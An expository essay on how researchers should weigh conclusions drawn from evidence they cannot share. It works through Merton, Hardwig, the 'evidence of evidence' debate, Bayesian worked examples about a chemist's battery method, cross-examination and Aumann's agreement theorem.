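# How evidence that cannot be shared affects belief and deference in research communities

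## What it means to hold evidence that cannot be shown

Researchers sometimes reach conclusions from evidence that they are not allowed to show their colleagues. Suppose a chemist is about to spend a year on a method for predicting which battery cells will catch fire. A colleague at another laboratory, who has seen data that cannot be shared, warns that the method fails on a common type of cell. The chemist could waste the year by ignoring a correct warning, or deprive the field of a working method by accepting a mistaken one. Either would be an error, so disbelieving the warning is not automatically the careful choice.

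### Undisclosable evidence and its neighbours

The colleague has *undisclosable evidence*, which is evidence that its holder could state but that a law, promise, risk or interest prevents them from showing to others in the field.

Much of the data that researchers fail to get from one another falls outside this definition. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) includes a questionnaire for people whose requests for data failed. It lists reasons the authors might have given, including that the data were lost, that they wanted co-authorship or money, that they were still using the data for another project, and that privacy or the law prevented sharing. Only the last is a clear case of undisclosable evidence. Authors who are still using their data will usually publish eventually and have to answer for what they said in the meantime. The distinction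 is less clear when a holder promises to release the evidence later. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes such an arrangement for dangerous material, in which researchers announce now that it exists and why they are withholding it, then release it once the risk has fallen. The firmer the promise, the more this resembles ordinary unpublished work.

Tacit skill is hard to put into words, so someone who does not share it may not be hiding anything. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes a group at Moscow State University that set small cylinders of sapphire vibrating and timed how long the vibrations took to die away. Western laboratories did not match the long times Moscow reported until 1999, some twenty years after the reports. The skill included finding a support for the crystal that absorbed no energy, and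 the Western laboratories struggled partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. Collins lists "concealed knowledge" separately from knowledge that nobody can yet set out, and the two call for different remedies. A visitor might well have learned the skill by working alongside the Moscow group, whereas visiting the colleague's laboratory will not help the chemist while the bar remains in place. Outsiders cannot always tell which situation they are in, though, and Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge can be ambiguous.

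Some evidence is public, but most people who hear about it cannot evaluate it themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other is on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The HAWK attack is easy to check, according to *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), because anyone can run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, and even a computer-checked proof of it may need an expert to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. A reader who doesn't know cryptography cannot judge that result alone but, unlike the chemist, can take it to any expert in the field, including one who would like to prove Anthropic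 wrong.

### Why holders withhold, and what they may still say

The reason for withholding matters to an outsider because it decides how much the holder can still say. Four reasons cover most cases.

The battery data may come from a military programme and be classified. Officials then control the wording of any public statement, and the holder may be unable to confirm that the data exist at all. Classification is a large enterprise. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) gives an official figure of $5.5 billion for US spending in 2001 on keeping classified documents secure.

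Some evidence is withheld because it is hazardous, such as data that show how to make a cell explode. The holder can speak fairly freely about consequences and remedies but has to stay vague about the mechanism. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They urged a faster move to those standards. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they had consulted the US government on what to disclose. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out that neither the companies nor the government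 had named the affected standards or made clear whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Such vagueness is hard to avoid when evidence is hazardous, since naming a standard would show an attacker where to look. Yet a few months earlier Anthropic had published the HAWK and AES attacks openly, noting that neither affected any system in use, so the decision to withhold seems to have depended more on the likely harm than on the subject.

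Commercial secrecy leaves the holder much more choice. If a battery maker owns the data, it can usually publish whenever it likes, and it profits when people believe favourable claims about its cells. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) evaluates a program that spots new research topics early, and discloses that the company Loxyn SAS withholds the program's specification for commercial reasons. The paper also leaves out results for the program's separate components, because these would help a rival to rebuild it. The secrecy therefore extends to any finding that hints at the design. Readers get the rule for scoring the predictions and can apply it with their own measure, but they cannot reproduce the paper's counts exactly.

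The colleague may instead have got the data from an engineer who asked not to be named. A holder who protects a source can often repeat what the source said but must cut whatever would identify them, and how much that removes varies a good deal. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use rankings of language models, draws on interviews with eight researchers. The consent terms rule out sharing the transcripts, but other scholars can ask for the interview guide and the codebook. *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (2025) also withholds its interview scripts and field notes, on the ground that deleting names would not stop people from recognising the participants. It prints quotations under pseudonyms, so outsiders can read the participants' own words, but only those the researchers picked.

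Researchers who hold evidence they cannot share can face conflicting duties. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) describes a Dutch code of conduct that requires researchers to make raw data available to other scientists on request, while data-protection law requires them to limit the sharing of data that could identify people. A researcher who refuses to share data may therefore have preferred to share it.

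### Holders, outsiders and cleared reviewers

The *holder* is the person or body that has the evidence that cannot be shared, here the colleague. An *outsider* is a researcher in the same field who hears the holder's conclusion but cannot see the evidence. The chemist is an outsider, but may be just as able as the colleague to interpret battery data. Sometimes there is also a *cleared reviewer*, who is allowed to see the evidence and reports a verdict on it to outsiders. In Navaie's proposal, researchers share sensitive material with vetted third parties who fill this role by trying to replicate the result or to break it.

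People who hold evidence they cannot share often work alongside people who have not seen it. In a conversation with fellow historian Proctor, Galison recalls that secrecy was "always just past the blackboard" when he was learning physics during the Cold War. Many of his teachers had worked on the atomic bomb or radar, or were still doing classified research.

### Credence, likelihood ratios and calibration

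How much the chemist should change their mind is a question about degrees of belief, or *credences*, which are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the chemist's credence that the method fails was 0.2 before the conversation, which is odds of 1 to 4.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a credence, and it is simplest in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the colleague's data are eight times more probable when the method fails than when it works, the ratio is 8. Someone who started with the chemist's odds of 1 to 4 and saw the data would multiply those odds by 8 to get 2 to 1, a credence of about 0.67. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower them.

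The chemist has only the colleague's statement, not the data the formula requires. *Deference* means moving one's belief towards another person's because that person holds it, without assessing their reasons. The argument for deference, that an outsider should simply adopt the evidence holder's view, works only if the statement can substitute for the data.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated person gives a hundred claims a credence of 0.8, about eighty of them are true. By this measure, dismissing warnings can be as inaccurate as fully trusting them. Suppose that warnings like the colleague's are right six times in ten. A chemist who ignores them all and stays at a credence of 0.2 is off by forty percentage points, and so is one who treats each of them as certain. Measuring calibration requires someone to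 eventually learn which warnings were right, and secrecy can hide the outcomes as well as the evidence.

### Merton's norms and Hardwig's reply

Scientists have long objected to evidence that cannot be shown. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists regard as binding. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism" (Merton's quotation marks) means that findings belong to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Disinterestedness concerns how the institution of science controls scientists' conduct, whatever their motives. Organised scepticism requires them to suspend judgement and to examine beliefs by logic and evidence. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis" of common ownership and wrote that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even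 when it serves no ulterior motive. He gave the example of the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished and whose modesty Merton called "seriously misplaced".

Evidence that cannot be shared breaks the rule of common ownership. It also limits organised scepticism, because critics cannot examine data they cannot see. It weakens universalism too, because the chemist has few impersonal criteria for judging the warning and has to consider who the colleague is and what the colleague stands to gain from it.

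Merton also thought that openness keeps scientists honest. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists have unusual moral integrity, and thought a better explanation for how rarely they commit fraud was that fellow experts can verify their results. Where that control by peers fails, he expected people to abuse the authority of experts. The essay's claim of a "virtual absence of fraud" looks too generous today, but the point about incentives does not depend on it.

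The philosopher Hardwig, however, argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that even in ordinary science, researchers constantly believe things on evidence they have never seen. On Hardwig's account, one person can have good reasons to believe a proposition because they have good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then divided up the analysis, measuring 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of its authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Scientists also do not routinely repeat one another's experiments. Hardwig wrote that they do so when an experiment is important and something about it seems "fishy".

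If Hardwig is right, the chemist cannot dismiss the colleague's claim merely because the chemist has not seen the data. Rejecting every claim on that basis would mean rejecting most of chemistry. We still need to explain what changes when the chemist could not see the data even by trying.

Hardwig's layman defers to an expert because he lacks the training to assess the evidence, so his judgement would be worse than the expert's. The chemist has the training and, given access to the data, might well read them better than the colleague did and spot a faulty sensor or a badly chosen sample. Hardwig's case for deference depends on a difference in competence, so it does not automatically apply when the difference is in access to the evidence.

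Another concerns what happens to people who are wrong. Hardwig remarks that bias or bad faith matters less among peers because "they will be found out", whereas a layman may have good reason to ask whether an expert is lying or has an interest in the answer. The physicists who wrote the paper worked under that threat, and one of them expected another group to produce a considerably better measurement within three years. The chemist is a peer by training but is in the layman's position for this one claim, and can reasonably question the colleague's motives. The chemist can still test the method independently, but finding that it works would not refute the colleague if the chemist does not know under which conditions it is supposed to have failed.

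People often don't check evidence even when they could, so this loss is easy to overstate. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping very capable AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone. But if hardly anyone in a field checks evidence, open evidence has less advantage over hidden evidence than Merton's account suggests. The advantage is greatest for claims that are both important and surprising because, according to Hardwig, those are the claims scientists do retest.

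In reply to Hardwig, Machery's *Science Without Trust* (2025) distinguishes two attitudes that are both called "trust". To trust a scientist's report, in Machery's sense, is to assume that the scientist has good reasons for it. To rely on the report is to assume only that the scientist can report on the basis of good reasons and is trying to. Someone who merely relies on a report believes that the claim might be true, and may act on it. Machery's example is a lost hiker who follows a stranger's uncertain directions and asks again on meeting somebody else. Similarly, the chemist can neither believe nor dismiss the colleague's report, and run a small trial on the suspect cells before committing the year. Machery holds that reliance is justified when the signs of competence and honest intention are genuine. But it is harder for the chemist than for the hiker to get an independent second opinion,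 because the next person the chemist asks may have heard about the data only from the same colleague.

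## Whether a claim of hidden evidence is itself evidence

The chemist cannot see the battery data but knows that a competent colleague says they exist and show the method failing. Feldman (2007), in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, offered a reason to give this report some weight: "evidence of evidence is evidence". More precisely, evidence that there is evidence for a claim is evidence for the claim.

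In Feldman's example, one detective has evidence that incriminates Lefty, another has evidence that incriminates Righty, and only one of the suspects can be guilty. Each detective reasonably believes their own suspect is guilty until they hear about the other's evidence. Feldman holds that if the two bodies of evidence are equally good, both detectives should then suspend judgement. A detective who still believed Lefty was guilty would be favouring one body of evidence merely because she had it first.

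Eder and Brössel (2019), in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, think that the division of labour in science largely depends on something like this principle. As a general rule, however, the principle is false.

### The black card

*Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson, 2011) gives the simplest counterexample. Someone draws a card at random from a standard deck of 52, and John knows which card it is. An outsider learns only that the card is black. This doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and so doubles the chance that John knows it is the ace of spades. That knowledge would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace.

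Yet the chance that the card is an ace has not changed. It was 4 in 52 before the outsider learned the colour and is 2 in 26 afterwards, and both equal 1 in 13. Learning that the card is black made each black ace twice as probable but ruled out the two red ones.

Fitelson assumes that evidence for a claim is whatever raises its probability. By that definition, A can be evidence for B, and B for C, without A being evidence for C. The chemist reasons that the warning is evidence that the colleague has damning data, and that such data would be evidence that the method fails. Both steps can be correct without the warning being evidence that the method fails.

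Feldman also defended a weaker version, on which anyone who has evidence that another person has evidence for a claim has *some* evidence for that claim. Comesaña and Tal (2015), in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, pointed out that this version is always true. Anyone who learns that the card is black also learns that it is "either black or an ace", and that statement slightly supports its being an ace. The same reasoning applies to any two claims that a person is unsure of, so the weaker version is of no use to the chemist.

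### Attempts to repair the principle

Roche (2014), in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, accepted the counterexample and looked for a condition that would exclude it. Let X be the news, Y the claim that someone has evidence, and Z the conclusion. If X supports Y and Y supports Z, then X supports Z as long as two further things are true:

P(Z | Y and X) ≥ P(Z | Y)

P(Z | not-Y and X) ≥ P(Z | not-Y)

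In words, once we know whether the person has the evidence, the news must not make the conclusion less probable. The card case violates the condition in the lower line. If the card is not the ace of spades, 3 of the other 51 cards are aces, so the chance of an ace is about 5.9%. If the card is also black, the only ace it could be is the ace of clubs, one of 25 cards, so the chance drops to 4%.

Ordinary testimony usually meets the condition. Roche imagines someone who expects a departmental meeting at 4:30 because the head of department announced that time by email. This person then learns that John, a trusted colleague, believes the meeting is at 3:30. If John has good evidence, perhaps of a change of plan, his belief doesn't weaken the case for 3:30. If his evidence falls short, it probably falls only a little short, because John rarely believes things without grounds. His belief therefore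 supports 3:30 either way.

The chemist can ask the same about the warning. If the colleague has the data, the warning hardly counts against the data. If the colleague has no data, the warning may be a hunch, which does no harm, or a bluff. A rival who bluffed mainly about methods that work, to keep others away from them, would break Roche's condition, because a groundless warning would then be a sign that the method was good.

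Tal and Comesaña (2017), in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, objected that the condition is stricter than necessary. If someone learns that the card is either the ace of spades or the jack of clubs, the chance of an ace rises to one half. The condition still fails, since a card that is not the ace of spades must now be the jack. They also argued that news of evidence can support a claim even if nobody has the evidence. If all the researchers studying a question announced that they had found excellent evidence and then died before describing it, their announcement would still count. In their own version, news that there is evidence for a claim supports the claim unless the news also defeats that support. The exception covers news such as "there is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it did not".

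Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, replied with two unrelated claims, that Aristotle snored and that there is a mouse in Moretti's house. Learning that Aristotle snored makes it more probable that both claims are true, and if both are true, there is certainly a mouse. His snoring is therefore evidence that there is evidence for the mouse, and it does not defeat that evidence, but it has no bearing on whether there is a mouse.

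Tal and Comesaña could answer, much as they did about the cards, that the snoring raises the chance of one particular truth that would guarantee a mouse, not the chance that there is any such truth. But this answer makes their principle nearly trivial when the evidence is conclusive. There is a truth that guarantees a mouse exactly when there is a mouse, so for conclusive evidence the principle reduces to the claim that evidence for the mouse is evidence for the mouse.

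Eder and Brössel stopped looking for a single rule and asked how the two people's evidence is related. They assume that nobody has false evidence and that both people would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. If the other person has everything the outsider has and something more, the outsider should adopt that person's credence. More often each has something the other lacks, and then the answer depends on how the pieces combine. Eder and Brössel use logarithms, but in terms of likelihood ratios their result is:

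ratio for both together = ratio for the outsider's evidence × ratio for the holder's evidence × fit

*Fit* compares how well the two pieces of evidence go together if the claim is true with how well they go together if it is false. It can be well above 1. In one of their examples, two lazy referees split a project report, one assessing the publications and the other everything else. Each finds that the project went well. This agreement would be surprising if the project had gone badly, so each referee should become considerably more confident on hearing the other's verdict. When fit is far enough below 1, it cancels or even reverses the effect of the other person's evidence.

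So the slogan does not hold in every case, but a sincere report from a reliable person normally makes what they report more probable. None of these principles settles how much more probable.

### Insight that nobody can communicate

The holder of the evidence must also decide whether to keep believing something on grounds that able colleagues cannot examine. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?*, van Inwagen (1996) raised this question about his own field, philosophy. He believed that free will is incompatible with determinism. David Lewis, whom he credited with "truly formidable intelligence", understood every argument van Inwagen could offer and rejected the belief.

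Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had "some sort of philosophical insight" that Lewis lacked and that he did not know how to communicate. He was not confident of this, but the alternative seemed to be giving up nearly all his philosophical opinions. He did not think those opinions had the kind of evidence found in courtrooms and laboratories, such as photographs, transcripts and meter readings. If they did, he thought, philosophers would agree far more than they do.

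An insight that its owner cannot put into words is closer to the Moscow group's tacit skill than to undisclosable evidence, but Feldman's answer to people who appeal to such insights is still useful. Each side knows that the other has an insight too, so someone who sticks to their own view regardless is in effect arguing, in Feldman's parody, that "gosh darn it, my insight supports P". He compares two people with equally good eyesight who look out at the same quad, where one seems to see the dean and the other sees nobody. Once they have told each other what they see, neither has any reason to think that the other's eyes, rather than their own, are at fault, and both should suspend judgement.

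This answer assumes that both sides have hidden evidence. The chemist has none to set against the colleague's, which if anything favours the colleague. Feldman's reasoning applies better when two holders of hidden evidence contradict each other, for example if a second laboratory announced that its own confidential tests showed the method working. Even then, he recommends suspending judgement only if the two bodies of evidence are equally strong, and nobody who hasn't seen both can easily tell whether they are.

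Van Inwagen's point about agreement also matters for hidden evidence. If able people study public evidence and remain unconvinced, that suggests the evidence is weak. Few people outside the colleague's laboratory have been able to study the battery data, so there are few such reactions to judge it by.

### The argument for deference

Where Feldman's principle holds, it implies only that the warning should raise the chemist's credence that the method fails. Full deference would mean adopting the colleague's credence. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that a person defers to an expert if they would rather make any decision using the expert's opinions than their own. Deference can be limited to a topic, so someone can defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. A chemist who deferred to the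 colleague about the method would use the colleague's credence in every decision that depended on whether the method fails.

The argument for doing this has five premises:

- Existence: the colleague has evidence that the method fails.
- Correct reading: the evidence supports that conclusion as strongly as the colleague thinks it does.
- Candour: the colleague is reporting what they actually believe.
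- Completeness: the colleague has left out nothing that would weaken the conclusion.
- Independence: the chemist has not already counted the same evidence.

If all five are true, the chemist can treat the warning as a substitute for the data. Each is open to a serious objection.

Evidence for a claim can exist whether or not the claim is true, so knowing only that it exists may not support the claim. Suppose the card John saw was the king of hearts. He then knows that the card is "either an ace or the king of hearts", which, taken alone, would put the chance of an ace at 4 in 5. Tal and Comesaña point out that John knows some truth of this form whichever card he saw. An outsider can therefore be certain that John has evidence this strong for an ace, and should still put the chance at 1 in 13, because the evidence is misleading for 48 of the 52 cards. Similarly, a colleague with a large enough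 dataset could probably find something in it that counts against almost any method, so the chemist needs to know that the data as a whole count against this one.

The holder's reading of the evidence is doubtful whenever the outsider might interpret it better. Eder and Brössel note that patients often have more evidence about an injury than their physicians, because they know where it hurts and how the ankle bent. Physicians ask for that evidence and interpret it themselves instead of adopting their patients' opinions, but the chemist cannot do this. Some holders will admit that they may have misread the data, and Dorst and colleagues show that it can make sense to defer to an expert who is unsure whether they deserve deference. But holders can only allow for the mistakes that occur to them, and the people who might think of others cannot see the evidence.

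A colleague's candour is hardest to assume when they gain from being believed. If they would give the same warning whether or not the method failed, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, however good their data are. Hiding the evidence also weakens the fear of being found out, which Merton and Hardwig counted on to keep researchers honest.

An honest report can also mislead by omission. In another of Fitelson's examples, the fact that Joe is over 35 is weak evidence that he is bald, but his full head of white hair is conclusive evidence that he is not. Someone who knew both facts and reported only his age would be telling the truth but supporting a false conclusion.

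Eder and Brössel describe a subtler case, in which a detective, Melina, has evidence against Lefty and knows that the chief of police is having a secret affair with him. A second detective, who has worked with the chief, announces that they have found evidence against Righty. Melina can believe this and still not change her mind, because the affair would explain why the chief's investigation found evidence against Righty and none against Lefty. The chemist may not know of any similar reason why the colleague would report only some results. The colleague may not even have chosen to omit the others, since a contract or a classification rule may determine which results the colleague can mention.

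The hidden evidence may not be independent of the chemist's own, because the chemist may have already heard it without realising. Eder and Brössel imagine a host who expects Ben at a party and learns that Ann has exactly the same evidence that he is coming. The host should not become more confident, and their formula gives this result. If both people have the same evidence, with a ratio of 4, multiplying the two ratios gives 16. But the second copy was bound to match the first whether or not Ben was coming, so it adds nothing. Fit is therefore one quarter, which brings the total back to 4. In the chemist's case, the initial credence of 20% might rest partly on a rumour that started with the colleague's data. Ruling out such double counting requires knowing where the evidence came from, which its holder is often unable to say.

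These doubts accumulate. If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is only a 59% chance that all five are true. That is a reason not to defer fully, but not a reason to ignore the colleague, because a warning can be useful even when a premise is false. For example, if the colleague has read somewhat too much into the data, the data may still point in the right direction.

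### What cross-examination tests

Courts regularly rely on witnesses to report things the jury did not see, and most legal systems let the opposing side question them. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, argue that the main aim of this questioning is to produce *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about a person's evidence or how they formed their belief. The questioner does not need a rival account of the crime. If the street was too dark to see clearly, that weakens an eyewitness report equally whether the report helps or harms the defendant.

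Their cases differ in what the questioning exposed. In the English case *R v Turnbull* (1977), the defence brought out that an eyewitness had seen the suspect only briefly, from a distance and in poor light. In a Colombian trial over the death of a student, Luis Colmenares, defence lawyers produced records that placed a supposed eyewitness on duty as a security guard at a building far from the scene. At a Canadian murder trial of eight members of a motorcycle club, a witness claimed to have overheard a remark suggesting the killing was planned. Under questioning he admitted that he had been very drunk, and he had not mentioned the remark in his first statement to the police. In the 1995 trial of O.J. Simpson, the detective who had found a bloody glove at Simpson's home denied under oath that he had ever used a certain racial slur, but the defence had tapes of him using it, though they proved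 nothing about the glove.

The chemist can make only some of these checks. The chemist may be able to find out whether the colleague ever worked anywhere that had such data, whether the warning has changed since the colleague first gave it, and whether the colleague has been truthful about other things. The equivalent of asking about the street lighting would be to ask how many cells the laboratory tested, at what temperature, with which sensors, and who chose the sample. The colleague may be unable to answer without giving away the data.

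The checks that remain when evidence cannot be shared mostly test whether the evidence exists and whether the person describing it is being honest. They do little to test whether that person has read it correctly or whether it is complete, so a sincere colleague who had misread a faulty sensor would pass them all.

Cross-examination can also discredit a witness who is right. The detective's false denial did not show that he was wrong about where he found the glove. But a witness who answers hard questions well usually becomes more believable, and people with sound evidence lose that chance when they cannot answer. A colleague with excellent data may then give an outsider the same replies as a colleague with none.

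### How far one warning should move the chemist

Suppose the chemist again starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, but the hidden data are stronger than before, with a likelihood ratio of 20. Seeing them would raise the odds to 5 to 1, a credence of 83%.

The chemist has only the warning, so the ratio that matters is between how often people warn about methods that fail and how often they warn about methods that work. Suppose there are 1,000 methods like this one, 200 that fail and 800 that work. Damning data turn up for 60% of the methods that fail and, misleadingly, for 3% of those that work, a ratio of 20. Colleagues always give a warning when they have damning data, and a fifth of the time when they have none, because of a misreading, a rumour or a grudge.

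| | Method fails (200) | Method works (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings with damning data behind them | 120 | 24 |
| Warnings without such data | 16 | 155 |
| All warnings | 136 | 179 |

Colleagues therefore warn about 68% of the methods that fail and about 22% of those that work, a likelihood ratio of about 3. The odds go from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, and the chemist's credence should rise to 43%. Counting gives the same answer, since 136 of the 315 warnings are correct. (Silence from a colleague who would have spoken up is informative too, and on these figures would lower the credence to about 9%.)

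Most of the difference between 83% and 43% comes from the 155 groundless warnings about methods that work. Even if the hidden data were stronger, with a ratio of 200, the ratio for the warning would rise only to about 3.4, and the chemist's credence to 46%. Insisting that the evidence is overwhelming therefore gives outsiders little extra reason to believe the conclusion, unless people rarely say such things without good evidence.

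Reducing the number of groundless warnings would help much more. If colleagues without data gave a warning one time in twenty instead of one in five, the ratio would be about 8 and the credence 66%. Good cross-examination could have this kind of effect. These figures are invented, and the real rate of groundless warnings is especially hard to estimate because secrecy hides which warnings had data behind them.

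On the figures in the table, the right figure for a chemist who hears the warning is 43%. A chemist who deferred completely would be at 83%, which is 40 percentage points too high, and one who ignored the warning would stay at 20%, which is 23 points too low. If groundless warnings were as rare as one in twenty, the right figure would be 66%. Ignoring the warning would then be the worse mistake, with an error of 46 points compared with 17 for deferring.

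The choice also affects what the chemist should do next. Suppose a three-month trial would reveal whether the method fails, and going ahead with a failing method would waste twelve months. If the chemist's credence that the method fails is 20%, the expected waste is 2.4 months, which is less time than the trial would take. At 43%, the expected waste is about 5.2 months, so the trial is worth running. A chemist who deferred and believed at 83% that the method fails might abandon it without a trial, and in 57 cases out of 100 the abandoned method would have worked.

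## What is lost when researchers exchange conclusions without evidence

Suppose that, instead of hearing a single warning, the chemist can talk with the colleague for as long as they like, but they may tell each other only their credences that the method fails. Each hears the other's number, revises their own and replies with the new one. Two people can sometimes recover all of each other's hidden evidence this way, but sometimes they agree at once and learn nothing.

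### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A *prior* is someone's credence before they receive some information, and a *posterior* is their credence afterwards. Something is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. The theorem holds even if the two have seen completely different evidence.

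To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the colleague's credence is 70%. Then every body of evidence the colleague might have, given what is common knowledge, leads to 70%. Someone who knew only what is common knowledge would average over those possibilities and also arrive at 70%. The chemist's credence is common knowledge too, so by the same argument it must equal this person's, which is 70%.

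Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample, someone draws a number from 1 to 4, and the question is whether it is 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. The number is 1, so Alice's credence is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence. But Bob thinks the number might be 3, in which case Alice would not know whether Bob's credence was 1/3 or 1. Their credences are therefore not common knowledge, which is why they can differ.

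Besides common knowledge of the credences, the theorem requires a common prior and common knowledge that both people are rational, meaning that they update by Bayes' rule. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* lists four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses without stating them. Two of them are common knowledge of what the shared prior is and common knowledge that each person updates only on truths. Lederman shows that the theorem can fail if any of the four is weakened in a natural way.

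The common prior is the hardest assumption to accept. Aumann remarked that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson replies that something must have caused any difference in priors, such as a different teacher or career. He argues that the two people had the same prior before that influence, so they really differ in their experiences. For genetic causes, he asks how much confidence people should have in an opinion they would have reversed with different genes. This is a good reason for people to doubt their own priors, but it doesn't mean that two researchers have the same prior.

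The idealisation is useful here because it assumes every premise of the argument for deference except independence. Anything the two researchers still fail to learn from each other must be due to exchanging conclusions instead of evidence.

### Swapping probabilities

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) turned the theorem into a procedure. The two people take turns announcing their credences, and each revises based on what the other's announcement reveals. If there are finitely many things each might have learned, they end up with the same credence.

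In Aumann's example, Alice first says 1/2. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would say it whichever half she had seen. Bob says 1/3, so everyone now knows that the number is not 4. If Alice had seen the upper half, she would conclude that the number was 3 and say 0. She says 1/2 again, so Bob can rule out 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

Here Bob works out what Alice must have seen to say what she said, rather than compromising with her. A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, stresses that this differs from haggling, and warns that a human who tries it may hear "70%" and have no idea what it implies.

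Aaronson asked how long such a conversation would take. For two people to agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of messages they need is at most on the order of

1 / (δε²)

Halving the tolerance ε quadruples the number of messages needed, but this number does not depend on how much the two people know. The result still holds if each message is only two bits long, which is enough to indicate roughly whether a credence is high, low or in between.

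*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) explains why two people who exchange conclusions about a yes-or-no question can't keep disagreeing substantially. Whenever they disagree substantially, the next announcement adds at least a fixed minimum amount of public information about the answer. The total amount of information about the answer is limited, so the substantial disagreement has to end.

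Aaronson also shows how much this differs from ordinary conversation. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice answers 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than a compromise between the two. Under the same assumptions, a colleague whose estimate is 83% would expect the chemist to move to about 83%. The chemist in the earlier example stopped at 43% because real colleagues sometimes give groundless warnings.

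Outside the ideal case, a credence reported alone also leaves out how much evidence supports it. Aumann imagines two people who toss the same coin, whose bias is equally likely to take any value, without knowing how many tosses the other has made. Suppose one has seen a single head, and so puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other reports 1/3. If that 1/3 is based on a single tail, the pooled evidence gives 1/2, but if it is based on 33 heads in 100 tosses, the pooled evidence gives about 34%. Ideal reasoners would resolve this by continuing to talk, using a shared prior about how many tosses each was likely to have made, but the chemist has no such prior about the colleague's laboratory.

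Two experts who share only their probability estimates can't safely stop as soon as the estimates match. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which two perfectly rational people take turns saying 1/4, four times in all, and then both move to 3/4. Each repetition rules out a possibility that would have made one of them certain. They prove that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, provided nobody contradicts a person who has claimed certainty. A record that two experts agreed is therefore weak evidence that they had finished learning from each other.

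### Agreement without accuracy

Aaronson's bound concerns only how fast people come to agree, and he says that whether their beliefs match reality is "irrelevant" to it. People can agree perfectly and still hold beliefs far from what their combined evidence would support.

The standard example is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two random bits. Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the probability that the results differ. Whichever side Alice sees, Bob's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so her credence is 1/2. The same is true for Bob. Announcing these credences reveals nothing about the coins, because each would have said 1/2 either way. Alice and Bob agree perfectly by Aumann's standard, and repeating the exchange would not change their credences, but they would know the answer immediately if they showed each other their coins.

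The chemist could be in the same position. Suppose the colleague's data show that the method fails with one of two common electrolytes and works with the other, but the colleague isn't allowed to say which one fails. The chemist's cells all contain the same one of the two, but the colleague doesn't know which. Each puts the chance that the method will fail on the chemist's cells at 1/2. Although they agree, the chemist may lose a year because neither could learn from the other what one sentence would have told them.

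Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described such cases as "rare". In their model, for almost every prior, the two people need only one round of announcements to reach the credence they would have reached by pooling their evidence. The LessWrong review uses dice to explain why. If Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in secret, both put the chance that the rolls match at 1/6, and neither learns anything from the other's answer. But if the dice are slightly uneven, each face might have a different probability between 16.4% and 17.0%. If Alice then rolls a six, she says 17.0%, and Bob can infer her roll from that number.

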